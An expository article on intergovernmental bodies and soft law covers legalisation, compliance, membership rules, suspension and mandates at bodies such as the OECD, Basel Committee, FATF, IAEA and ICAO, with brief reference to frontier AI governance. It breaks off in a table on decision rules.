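# Intergovernmental bodies and non-binding standards: membership, mandates, influence and the case of advanced AI

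## Intergovernmental bodies and non-binding standards: the basic parts

An intergovernmental body is an organisation, committee or forum whose members are states or their public authorities. Governments use these bodies to deal with matters that cross borders, such as air travel, food safety, bank regulation and whaling. Many of the bodies write standards that states have no legal duty to follow, which lawyers call soft law. Hard law consists mainly of treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that consent to them under international law.

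Soft law is common between governments. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, compare it with commercial practice. Two large firms may sign a non-binding letter of intent on the way to a contract, but they rarely leave an important final agreement unenforceable, whereas states routinely do.

### Members and forms of body

A member state has accepted the terms on which a body works. In return it gets a seat, takes part in decisions and, in most organisations, pays a share of the costs. How a state joins, which officials sit in its chair and what it must do to leave all depend on the form of the body. Four forms are common:

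- An organisation founded by treaty. Governments sign a founding treaty and then ratify it, which means completing whatever approval their own constitutions demand. The International Whaling Commission works in this way under a convention of 1946. The member is the state as a whole, so a new government inherits the membership, and leaving takes formal notice. Japan gave such notice, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, according to *Japan's Whaling and Duty to Cooperate with the IWC* (2020).
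- A committee inside an existing organisation. The parent organisation sets it up by its own decision, without a new treaty. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization created the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards, in the early 1960s. A state that belongs to either parent can join by notifying them.
- A network of regulators without a treaty. The members are central banks or supervisory agencies, not foreign ministries, and scholars call such a body a transgovernmental network. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best-known case. Officials who agree on a text there can commit their own agency at most, and not their parliament.
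- A summit or dialogue. Heads of government or ministers meet, talk and publish a declaration. The Group of Seven (G7) has no founding treaty and no secretariat, meaning a permanent staff that serves the members. A country takes part because the others invite it. In 2014 the others stopped inviting Russia.

In practice, some bodies mix these forms. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is not based on a treaty, but it has a secretariat at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Turner, 2015, *The Financial Action Task Force*).

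### The founding document and the standards

Whether a body's founding document binds its members is a separate question from whether the standards it issues bind them. People often miss this distinction when they call a whole body "binding" or "voluntary".

The whaling convention is a binding treaty, and the catch limits that the commission adopts under it also bind every member that does not lodge an objection. The United Nations General Assembly also rests on a treaty, the UN Charter, but *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that the Assembly has no formal power to legislate, even though many of its declarations use the language of law. The OECD is based on a convention too, but its guidelines for multinational companies are recommendations. A state that joins such an organisation takes on legal duties, such as paying its contributions, but has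 no legal duty to follow the guidelines.

A body without a treaty almost never issues binding standards, because it has no legal power over states. Its standards can still become law, but only when national authorities write them into domestic rules, as many countries have done with the Basel Committee's standards for banks.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal force is only one of the ways in which international rules differ. Abbott and colleagues place rules on three scales, which together measure what they call legalisation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that the state must answer for its conduct under the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision is the degree to which a rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties the authority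 to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules. Each scale can vary without the others. Abbott and colleagues rate three well-known instruments as follows:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), World Trade Organization | High | High | High: panels and an appeal tribunal decide disputes |
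| Treaty of 1963 against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | Fairly high | Almost none |
| Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe | None: the parties expressly ruled it out | Moderate | Little |

The G7 rates low on obligation, precision and delegation. The whaling regime has the same profile as the test ban, with high obligation and precision but low delegation, according to the analysis *Can Legalization Last?*. A regime's ratings can also change while its text stays the same. The World Trade Organization's appeal tribunal lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and the trade agreements have since delegated less in practice than their text provides.

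Obligation matters because it affects what an injured state can do after a breach. Under a treaty, the state can claim reparation, take the dispute to any court or tribunal that both sides have accepted, and respond with proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing a concession. If the text is non-binding, it can protest and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference greatly changes how states behave, but they observe that states take great care in choosing between binding and non-binding texts, which suggests that governments believe it does.

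Diplomats can nonetheless word a binding treaty so loosely that it has little force. Parties to the UN climate convention must act to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. Members of the International Monetary Fund must only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. By contrast, Agenda 21, the programme on environment and development that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is long and detailed but not binding.

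Precision and delegation sometimes work against each other, because a detailed rule leaves a third party little to decide. *The Concept of International Delegation* therefore treats high precision as a possible sign of low delegation. In the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States wanted exact definitions of every crime in order to limit the court's discretion. Where a body has no judges or inspectors, states will interpret a vague rule themselves, usually in their own favour. A precise rule at least allows others to see when a state has departed from it.

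Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Guzman and Meyer draw the line at legal force. Under the scheme of three scales, an agreement is already soft if it is weak on any one of them, so a vague treaty counts. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, attribute the disagreement to a difference in viewpoint. A judge settling a dispute must decide whether an instrument binds, while a negotiator can choose among many degrees of commitment. Legal force is the more useful dividing line for the output of intergovernmental bodies, and the scales then describe how demanding a non-binding text is and who oversees it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use the term far more loosely. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, include insurance requirements and laboratory procedures.

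### Why governments choose soft law

Treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. The Uruguay Round of trade negotiations took eight years (Raustiala, 2000, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*), and much of the time in such talks goes into arguments over single phrases. Once signed, some treaties are ratified quickly and others wait for years, and some signatories never ratify at all (*Delayed Ratification*, 2011). In the United States, the traditional route requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Regulators avoid this process when they agree among themselves on a non-binding text, which Turner counts as a main reason why treaties are rare in financial regulation.

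The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) shows that governments can keep to a treaty's limits without ratifying it. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not seek ratification either. Both superpowers still kept to the limits for several years, each on condition that the other did.

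Soft law is also easier to revise. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) observe in *Checking for Updates* that most international agreements run indefinitely, while the problems they address and the wishes of the parties keep changing. Guzman and Meyer add that a state may break a rule either to exploit partners who still keep it or, if the rule has become a bad one, to push everybody towards a better one. Both kinds of breach have milder consequences under soft law, so it is attractive where governments expect the rule to become outdated and have less to fear from cheating.

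States lose less by leaving or falling short of a non-binding standard than a treaty, an advantage that negotiators seldom mention. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation. Guzman and Meyer stress that the injured side does not gain what the offender loses, and that retaliating harms the injured side too. A harder commitment prevents some breaches but makes each remaining breach more damaging to the parties as a group. Governments do better with soft law when this extra damage exceeds the value of preventing those breaches.

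Governments can also commit to more ambitious targets when missing them has few consequences. Those that worry about their compliance record resist any binding target they might miss. Governments made both binding and non-binding agreements on North Sea pollution, and Raustiala reports that the non-binding ones went much further.

Soft law also has drawbacks. A promise that is easy to break is a weak signal of intent, whereas a treaty can create duties in domestic courts, give a tribunal the power to fill gaps and make monitoring easier. According to Shaffer and Pollack, states therefore tend to prefer hard law where cooperation promises large benefits and cheating would be both tempting and harmful. Some governments also promote a new non-binding text to weaken a treaty they dislike, rather than to cooperate. All the advantages listed above should be treated with some caution, because most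 explanations of informal bodies are functional, as Roger (2016) remarks in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. They are based on the idea that states choose the form that best fits the problem, which can explain why a form is useful but not which governments wanted it or who lost by it.

### Compliance, effectiveness and legitimacy

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left results out of the three scales so that researchers could ask separately whether more legalisation leads to better conduct. Answering that question requires distinguishing compliance from effectiveness.

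Compliance is the match between a country's conduct and a standard, which an observer can check by comparing the two. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that a body or its standard causes. Establishing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the standard, which nobody can observe directly.

Whaling is the classic example of high compliance with almost no effect. Raustiala writes that for most of the regime's history, the total quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Members could easily keep to them, and the whales gained almost nothing. Even compliance was lower than it had seemed, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen 1993) gives the commission a low score from 1949 to the mid-1960s, a better one until the late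 1970s and a declining one after that.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is harder to judge. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final data for 2008 to 2012. Nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their targets allowed, but they made up the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, such as buying carbon units abroad, so all 36 complied. Together they beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The paper attributes 2.2 billion tonnes of that to "hot air", the surplus that arose because the treaty measured reductions from 1990 and economies such as Russia's collapsed after that year, so that Russia had already met its target when it ratified the treaty.

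There is some evidence that the protocol had an effect. Emissions in the European Union and Japan were at least 20 per cent below the central projections from the years after 1997, according to Climate Policy's *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (2016). But the forecasters could not have foreseen the recession of 2008 and 2009, which explains some of the gap.

A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but it still slows them down. When the US state of Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, thinks that human rights treaties may work the same way, with many parties falling short at any given time but improving their conduct over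 the years. In his view, critics who refuse to infer success from compliance should be equally reluctant to infer failure from non-compliance.

The opposing worry goes back to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom challenged research that had found that states comply well with little enforcement. If governments agree only to what they would have done anyway, good compliance is not evidence of cooperation. This applies to non-binding standards at least as much as to treaties, so a long list of adherents does not prove that a standard has changed anything.

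Legitimacy can mean a body's right to set rules (the normative sense) or the belief, among those the rules affect, that it has this right (the empirical sense). According to Raustiala, international rules get their legitimacy, with few exceptions, from the explicit consent of states. That basis is missing for a rule-taker, a country that follows a standard it had no part in writing. In *Between a Soft and a Hard Place* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Cristina Elena Popa Tache and Cătălin-Silviu Săraru describe countries outside the European Union that adopt its banking standards to keep access to markets. They use a common distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from participation and accountability, and output legitimacy, which comes from rules that work. A small group of experts may have plenty of output legitimacy but very little input legitimacy.

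It is hard for an intergovernmental body to have the consent of many states and still change the conduct of the few countries or companies that matter most. Governments that must all agree tend to settle on something the most reluctant of them can already accept, so the standard has many adherents but little influence. A few willing states can go further on their own, but they have no authority over the rest, and those whose conduct matters most may stay outside. This problem arose long ago in whaling and banking. It is now pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a handful of companies in very few countries build them.

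## Membership: who joins and who speaks for a country

A membership rule settles who founds a body, who may apply, what test applicants must pass, who decides on admission and whether members can suspend one another. The rule determines whose agreement the body will need and whose conduct it can hope to influence. Most bodies follow one of four rules:

| Rule | Example | Test for a new member | Who decides | Size |
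|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every state | United Nations (UN) | Accepts the Charter and is able and willing to carry it out | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | 193 states |
| Club with an entry test | OECD | Laws and policies match the club's standards | All members, unanimously | 38 states |
| Small core that grows | Basel Committee | Weight of its banks in international finance | Governors and heads of supervision from existing members | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions |
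| Small core that grows | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Strategic importance and a satisfactory evaluation | Existing members, by consensus | 38 jurisdictions, one of them suspended, and two regional organisations |
| Open membership with a small council | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Able and willing to meet a member's obligations | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | About 180 states, 35 of them on the Board |
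| Open membership with a small council | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | None for UN members | No decision needed for UN members | 193 states, 36 of them on the Council |

### Bodies open to every state

UN agencies are easy to join. A UN member joins the ICAO, which sets standards for air travel, by notifying the United States government, which keeps the 1944 founding convention. A state outside the UN needs four-fifths of the votes in the ICAO's Assembly. Nobody examines a UN member's aviation law first, so a government can join without changing anything at home. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative, also has open membership.

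Even bodies with open membership face disputes over who counts as a state. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the IAEA's Board based on the agency's archives, records that the countries drafting the agency's statute in 1956 argued over which Chinese government to invite to the founding conference. In 2011, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine. American law forbade funding any UN body that did so, and the United States stopped paying its contribution, which was more than a fifth of UNESCO's budget.

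### A club with an entry test: the OECD

At the OECD, an applicant has to change its laws before it gets a seat. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The Council, where all members sit, assesses the country against a framework for prospective members and decides by consensus whether to open discussions.
2. The Secretary-General drafts a roadmap, which the Council also approves by consensus. According to Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD*, it lists the committees that will review the candidate and the basis on which they will judge it.
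3. The candidate submits an "initial memorandum", in which it assesses itself against the OECD's standards.
4. The committees examine its legislation, policy and practice, and ask for changes. Each then sends the Council a formal opinion.
5. The candidate concludes an agreement on the organisation's privileges and immunities. The roadmap for Indonesia, published by the OECD, requires this before the Council decides on an invitation.
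6. The Council decides unanimously whether to invite the country.
7. The two sides sign an accession agreement, and the candidate completes its domestic approval.

The OECD sets no deadline for accession, and the pace depends largely on how quickly the candidate supplies information and changes its rules. Colombia received its roadmap in 2013 and joined in 2020. It was one of eight countries that joined between 2007 and 2021, bringing the total to 38. Six more candidates began the process in January 2022 (Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania), and Indonesia and Thailand followed in 2024. Since 2007, accession agreements have also required new members to report to certain committees after joining, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*.

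The OECD's test for new members is demanding. Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval* reports that the country needs approval from 25 committees and must incorporate more than 270 legal instruments into its laws, policies and practices. Bulgaria's foreign minister told parliament in 2026 that membership depended on it passing a package of laws by the end of July, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*. Governments accept such demands partly because they want the reforms anyway. Experts quoted in CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls* (2026) think Thailand and Indonesia want to gain credibility, attract investment and lock in changes that a later government might undo.

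Because every decision needs consensus, though, one member can hold up a candidate for reasons unrelated to the test. By mid-November 2026 Romania had 24 of its 25 formal opinions, its prime minister announced in Europa FM's *Premierul Luca Niculescu, despre aderarea României la OCDE* (2026). Two weeks later Bulgaria's ambassador to the European Union (EU) said the Trade Committee was still waiting for American consent to all three EU candidates, according to Večernji list's *Kako je i Hrvatska postala žrtva trgovinskog rata*. Croatia had finished with 21 committees by early December. In Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026), its economy minister blamed trade friction between the EU and the United States, not any shortcoming in its bid. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but trade friction would also explain why three quite different countries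 were delayed at the same time.

### Small cores that grow: Basel and the FATF

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Herstatt Bank in West Germany left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The twelve participating countries were the group's ten original members, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Spain joined in 2001.

The financial crisis of 2008 ended this arrangement. The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes the largest emerging economies, met in Washington that November and called on the financial standard-setters to review their membership. In March 2009 the committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia. Three months later it added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore. That made 27 jurisdictions, and the EU became the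 28th in 2014.

The Basel Committee's charter requires it to consider, when admitting members, how much a country's banks matter to international financial stability. A small country cannot meet this test, however well it supervises its banks. Many such countries still adopt the Basel standards and have long complained of being rule-takers.

Securities regulators expanded their membership faster. According to Rogge's *Transnational Financial Rulemaking*, 11 agencies from North and South America decided in 1983 to turn their regional association into a worldwide one, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Regulators from France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom joined a year later, and IOSCO now covers more than 130 jurisdictions.

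The FATF's membership is a compromise between a small core and worldwide reach. The G7 founded it in Paris in 1989 with 16 members, and it had 28 by 1992. According to U4, a Norwegian resource centre on corruption, an applicant must be "strategically important", which depends on factors such as the size of its economy and banking sector. It must also commit itself politically to the standards and pass an evaluation. Indonesia, the newest member, joined in October 2023 after about five years as an observer.

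Countries that do not qualify for FATF membership can join one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering. FinIntegrity (2026), a group that writes on illicit finance, says that members of a regional body accept the same kind of periodic peer evaluation as FATF members. The standards reach about 200 jurisdictions this way. The regional bodies attend the FATF's plenary meeting as associate members, but only FATF members make the decisions, so a country that belongs only to a regional body takes on most of a member's obligations without a vote on the standards.

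### Reserved seats at the IAEA

An organisation of 180 states needs a smaller group to run it between general meetings. Governments can easily join such an organisation, and they compete for seats in the smaller group rather than for membership.

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", taking into account their production of uranium and other raw materials. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten, which in practice brings the number of designated seats to 13. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms, 11 of them each year. In September 2026 it elected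 Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). An elected member cannot stand again for the following term, but the Board can designate the same country every year.

The American draft of 1955 already reserved seats for contributors and producers, on the grounds that the agency would depend on what they gave it. It proposed a Board of 16: five leading contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five more from among the main producers and contributors of material, and six elected members. Belgium, then a major source of uranium, said that there would be no agency without the producers and claimed representation as a right.

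Most of the 12 countries that negotiated the text accepted seats for the largest contributors. Mayhew shows that the separate seats for producers drew more criticism. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt wanted any country that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. India objected most strongly. Its delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

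The negotiators settled on 23 seats. In 1957 Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States took the first five. Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan got seats as the most advanced members of their regions, a rule that India had attacked. Czechoslovakia and Portugal got seats as producers and Sweden as a supplier of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected the other ten members.

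The statute does not say how to measure which country is most advanced, and the Board has never treated the question as purely technical. In 1957 Brazil held the designated seat for Latin America and Argentina held an elected seat. In 1963 Argentina held the designated seat and Brazil an elected one. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt for Africa instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear programme but had become isolated over apartheid.

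Africa and the Middle East also had trouble winning elected seats. According to the South African delegation, the negotiators had agreed informally that one of three seats not tied to a region would go to that area. But the agreement was never written down, some governments did not accept that it existed, and Morocco lost the vote in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that added two seats and fixed the area's share at three, but at the same session it again elected no African country. As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors called second-class membership. The amendment took effect in 1963 and brought the Board to 25 members.

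A larger expansion of the Board followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and they wanted more say in the organisation that would inspect them. The enlarged Board began work in 1973. An amendment adopted in 1984 created an extra designated seat for China.

Since then the composition of the Board has been almost impossible to change. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes at the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Governments adopted one in 1999 that would enlarge the Board to 43, but it had still not taken effect in 2026. The number of acceptances needed rises as members join, so the agency's growth has made it harder to change a formula that suited a much smaller organisation. Mayhew counts 12 members that belong to no regional group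 and therefore cannot sit on the Board.

### Three elections at the ICAO

The ICAO gives weight to the important states too, but makes them win a vote. Every three years its Assembly fills the 36 Council seats in three separate ballots:

- States of chief importance in air transport, such as the United States, China and France.
- States not already included that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, such as airports, radar and weather services.
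- States not already included whose election ensures that every major region has a seat.

In 2019 the three ballots filled 11, 12 and 13 seats. Each country chooses which group to stand in. All members vote in every ballot, so a small island state helps decide whether a major aviation power gets a seat.

Russia's recent experience shows the difference between election and designation. It stood for election in the first ICAO group in 2022 and received 80 of the 86 votes it needed, then lost again in 2025. At the IAEA, it kept its designated seat throughout the war in Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it "unacceptable" that a country with such a seat continued to violate another member's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the decision to designate the most advanced countries had a basis in the statute.

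Whether elected or reserved seats work better depends on the council's purpose. Elections let members punish a state whose conduct they reject, but the council may lose a country whose cooperation it needs. A reserved seat keeps that country on the council even when it is most unpopular, which is more useful when the council's job is to inspect reactors than when it is to condemn an invasion. Several proposals for an international AI body would follow the IAEA in reserving seats for the leading AI powers.

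### Suspension

A member can lose its rights without losing its membership. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if it falls two years behind with its contributions. Suspension from the UN for misconduct requires a recommendation by the Security Council, so each of the five permanent members can veto its own suspension. The UN has never used this procedure to suspend or expel a member. In 1974 the General Assembly bypassed the Security Council by refusing the credentials of South Africa's delegation.

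Bodies without a treaty face fewer procedural obstacles to suspending a member. The FATF barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards in June 2022, and suspended its membership on 24 February 2023. In its statement, as reproduced by a South African news site, the FATF (2023) said the war ran counter to the principles of security, financial integrity and mutual respect on which members had agreed to cooperate. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the rules on money laundering. The OECD ended its long-frozen accession talks with Russia in February 2022, the day after the invasion.

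The suspension took away Russia's say in the FATF, but Russia still had to pay its contribution and apply the standards, and it stayed in the FATF's network through the Eurasian regional body. In November 2026 a deputy governor of Russia's central bank told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing for an FATF evaluation in 2028, according to Prime's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). Russia evidently still wanted a good assessment, though that may have more to do with the financial cost of a bad one than with respect for the body.

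### Who sits in the chair

A country's seat is more useful if the person who holds it can carry out what they agree to. Governors at the IAEA are usually ambassadors in Vienna, who act on instructions from their capitals. They can speak for the whole government and trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, but they rarely control the ministry or regulator that must implement the agreement.

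The United States sends the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies to the Basel Committee, and the Treasury and the securities regulator are among the agencies that take part in the FATF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). Congress has given these agencies broad powers to write rules, so they can put an agreement into practice themselves if it falls within those powers. Central bankers are often also legally independent, so a change of government does not necessarily undo their commitments.

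Regulators who negotiate international standards must still follow domestic statutes. Basel III, the bank standards agreed after the 2008 crisis, relies heavily on credit ratings, but an American law of 2010 requires alternatives to them in capital rules, so the American version had to differ. Some members of Congress also object that regulators negotiate abroad before consulting at home. Bills introduced in the Congress of 2023–24 would have required regulators to notify the responsible committees and provide an economic analysis before proposing major rules that came from international bodies. The Congressional Research Service suspects the complaint is really that independent regulators pursue their own priorities, which the international agreements then reflect.

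Finance ministries have a different advantage, since they can take a bill to cabinet and defend it in parliament. This is useful at the FATF, whose standards call for criminal offences and police powers that no bank supervisor can create.

Scientists can agree on findings but cannot set policy. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, researchers write the reports, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, but it doesn't oblige any government to act on them.

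### Breadth against depth

When a body decides by consensus, its most reluctant member sets the limit, which is a simple argument for keeping the body small. Suppose that five states favour rules with a strictness of 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2, and that none will accept stricter rules than it favours. All five can agree only on 2, but the three that favour the strictest rules could agree on 8. Majority voting reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the middle voter favours 9 among those three and 8 among all five.

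Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which states join can change this result. In the example, the three keenest states would first agree on 8 and then admit the others, starting with the most willing. The fourth state would never have proposed 8, but it may prefer membership on those terms to staying outside. Once in, it cannot weaken the rule without the founders' consent. The body ends up with more than three members and stricter rules than all five would have written together. This works only if outsiders want what membership offers and existing rules are hard to reverse.

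Michael Gilligan added the qualification in 2004 that the trade-off arises when all members must adopt the same policy. When members can accept different commitments, as under the Kyoto Protocol, a reluctant state need not hold back the rest.

Evidence from existing bodies gives some support to both sides. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that clubs such as the OECD and the G7 can often move faster because their members are already somewhat aligned. But this supports having like-minded members more than it supports having few members, because two hostile powers can block each other as thoroughly as 190 states can.

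The world trade regime is better evidence for the trade-off. It began with 23 countries in 1947 and grew by admitting others one at a time, often on demanding terms. Its existing rules survived this growth, but the Doha Round, which began in 2001 with more than 140 members, never produced the broad agreement its founders wanted. Admitting countries one at a time can protect existing rules, but when decisions require consensus, each new member also gains the power to block new rules.

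The OECD fits the theory of Downs and his co-authors well, since candidates rewrite their laws to join. The FATF grew from 16 members to 40, and its standards became more detailed and stringent with each revision, according to FinIntegrity. In Basel, the enlarged committee agreed in 2010 to raise the minimum for banks' highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Having more members did not prevent stricter rules there, but the worst financial crisis in decades had just made all of them more willing to act, so we cannot tell from Basel III what enlargement would have done without a crisis.

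Sequential admission works least well for powerful states that can do without the organization. China and India have large economies but have never applied to join the OECD. The Basel Committee invited both to join in 2009 because their banks were important, and it did not require them to adopt its standards first.

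## Mandates and decision rules: what a body may do and how it decides

A seat gives a government a say only in what the body has the power to do. Members grant these powers in the founding document and sometimes add to them later. Seven powers are common, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- Convene. The body brings governments together to talk, as the G7 does.
- Study. It collects evidence and publishes findings without telling governments what to do. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate of this kind.
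- Recommend. It issues non-binding standards.
- Collect reports. Members have to tell the body what they have done. The International Labour Organization can ask for reports even on labour treaties that a member has not ratified.
- Review. The body, or other members acting through it, assesses a country's conduct and gives an opinion.
- Inspect. It sends its own staff to check the facts on the spot, so it depends less on what the government chooses to report.
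- Decide. It adopts rules or rulings that bind members without asking each of them to consent again.

The founding texts of five existing bodies give them very different powers:

| Body | Founding text | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Resolutions of its two parent organisations and the UN General Assembly, 1988 | Study, and at first recommend | Its reports stay neutral on policy |
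| FATF | Ministers' mandate of 2019 | Review | The mandate creates no legal rights or duties |
| IAEA | Statute of 1956 | Inspect | A state must first accept safeguards |
| OECD | Convention of 1960 | Decide | Any member can block a decision, and a member that abstains need not follow it |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention of 1944 | Decide | A state can depart from a standard if it gives notice |

The IPCC's mandate has narrowed. In 1988 the General Assembly asked it for recommendations as well as science, including possible elements of a climate convention. Governments took over the negotiations in 1990, and the panel later adopted the principle that its reports should not favour particular policies.

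A body can also have a strong power without the weaker ones. ICAO's Council can adopt standards and rule on disputes between members, but the Chicago Convention gave it no inspectors, and ICAO conducts safety audits under later agreements with the states concerned. The OECD can issue decisions that bind its members, but it has issued far more recommendations.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies, suggests that people designing AI governance should focus more on which functions AI needs than on which institution to copy. It lists the ICAO, the IAEA, the FATF and the Financial Stability Board as bodies that define standards and help states apply them consistently. But bodies with the same function can have very different powers. For example, governments have a treaty duty to disclose when they depart from an ICAO standard, but not when they depart from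 an FATF recommendation.

### How a civil aviation standard is made

In March 2014 a Malaysia Airlines jet vanished with 239 people on board, and searchers had only a vague idea of where it had gone down. The ICAO's response shows how a standard gets from proposal to adoption:

1. Proposal. A state, an international organisation or the ICAO's own staff can propose a standard. In this case, a special meeting in May 2014 called for worldwide flight tracking, and a conference of member states backed a specific rule in February 2015.
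2. Technical review. The Air Navigation Commission examines the proposal, usually with the help of a specialist panel. The commission has 19 members, whom states nominate for their expertise and the Council appoints.
3. Consultation. The secretariat sends the draft to all member states and to interested organisations, which normally have three months to comment. The commission then revises the text.
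4. Adoption. Two-thirds of the Council must vote in favour, which means 24 of its 36 members, however many attend. The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015.
5. Disapproval. The Council submits the text to all member states, which have at least three months to register their disapproval. The standard fails only if a majority disapproves, at present 97 of 193. No standard is known to have failed in this way.
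6. Application. Each state changes its own rules or notifies the ICAO that it will not. The tracking standard has applied since November 2018.

Under the standard, airlines must record the position of large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, unless air traffic controllers already receive it that often. For somewhat smaller aircraft and for other areas, the Council issued only a "recommended practice", which states are free to ignore.

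The order of these steps matters more than the size of the majority. Technical experts settle most of the text before any government votes on it. After the vote, a government that does nothing allows the standard to take effect, whereas it would have to act to join a treaty.

### Comply or notify

Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The state judges this for itself and needs no permission, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days of adoption if the Council has amended an existing standard. The Council then informs all other states.

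This arrangement lies between binding and voluntary. A state that has given notice need not follow the standard, but the duty to give notice binds every party to the convention. A government therefore breaks a treaty if it ignores an aviation standard without saying so, which is not true of an ordinary recommendation. Some lawyers call the standards binding with a right to opt out, and others call them voluntary with a duty of disclosure. In practice, states act much the same under either description.

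A country that notifies a lower standard also gives other states a legal ground for turning its aircraft away. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness only if the conditions for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Over the high seas, states cannot opt out of the Council's rules of the air.

The system relies on states to report their own departures from a standard, and this is its weak point. A government whose aviation authority has too few staff to enforce a standard may also have too few to compare its rules with the standard, in which case it reports no departures and appears to comply.

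### Consensus, majorities and weighted votes

The rules for taking decisions differ mainly in who can stop a proposal:

| Rule | Example | Who can stop a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | FATF | Any member that formally objects |
| Two-thirds majority | ICAO Council, adopting a standard | 13 of the 36 Council members |
| Weighted vote | International Monetary Fund, changing members' quotas (85 per cent needed) | The United States alone, with about 16.5 per cent of the votes |
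| Tacit acceptance | International Maritime Organization (IMO), after it has adopted an amendment on pollution | A third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage |

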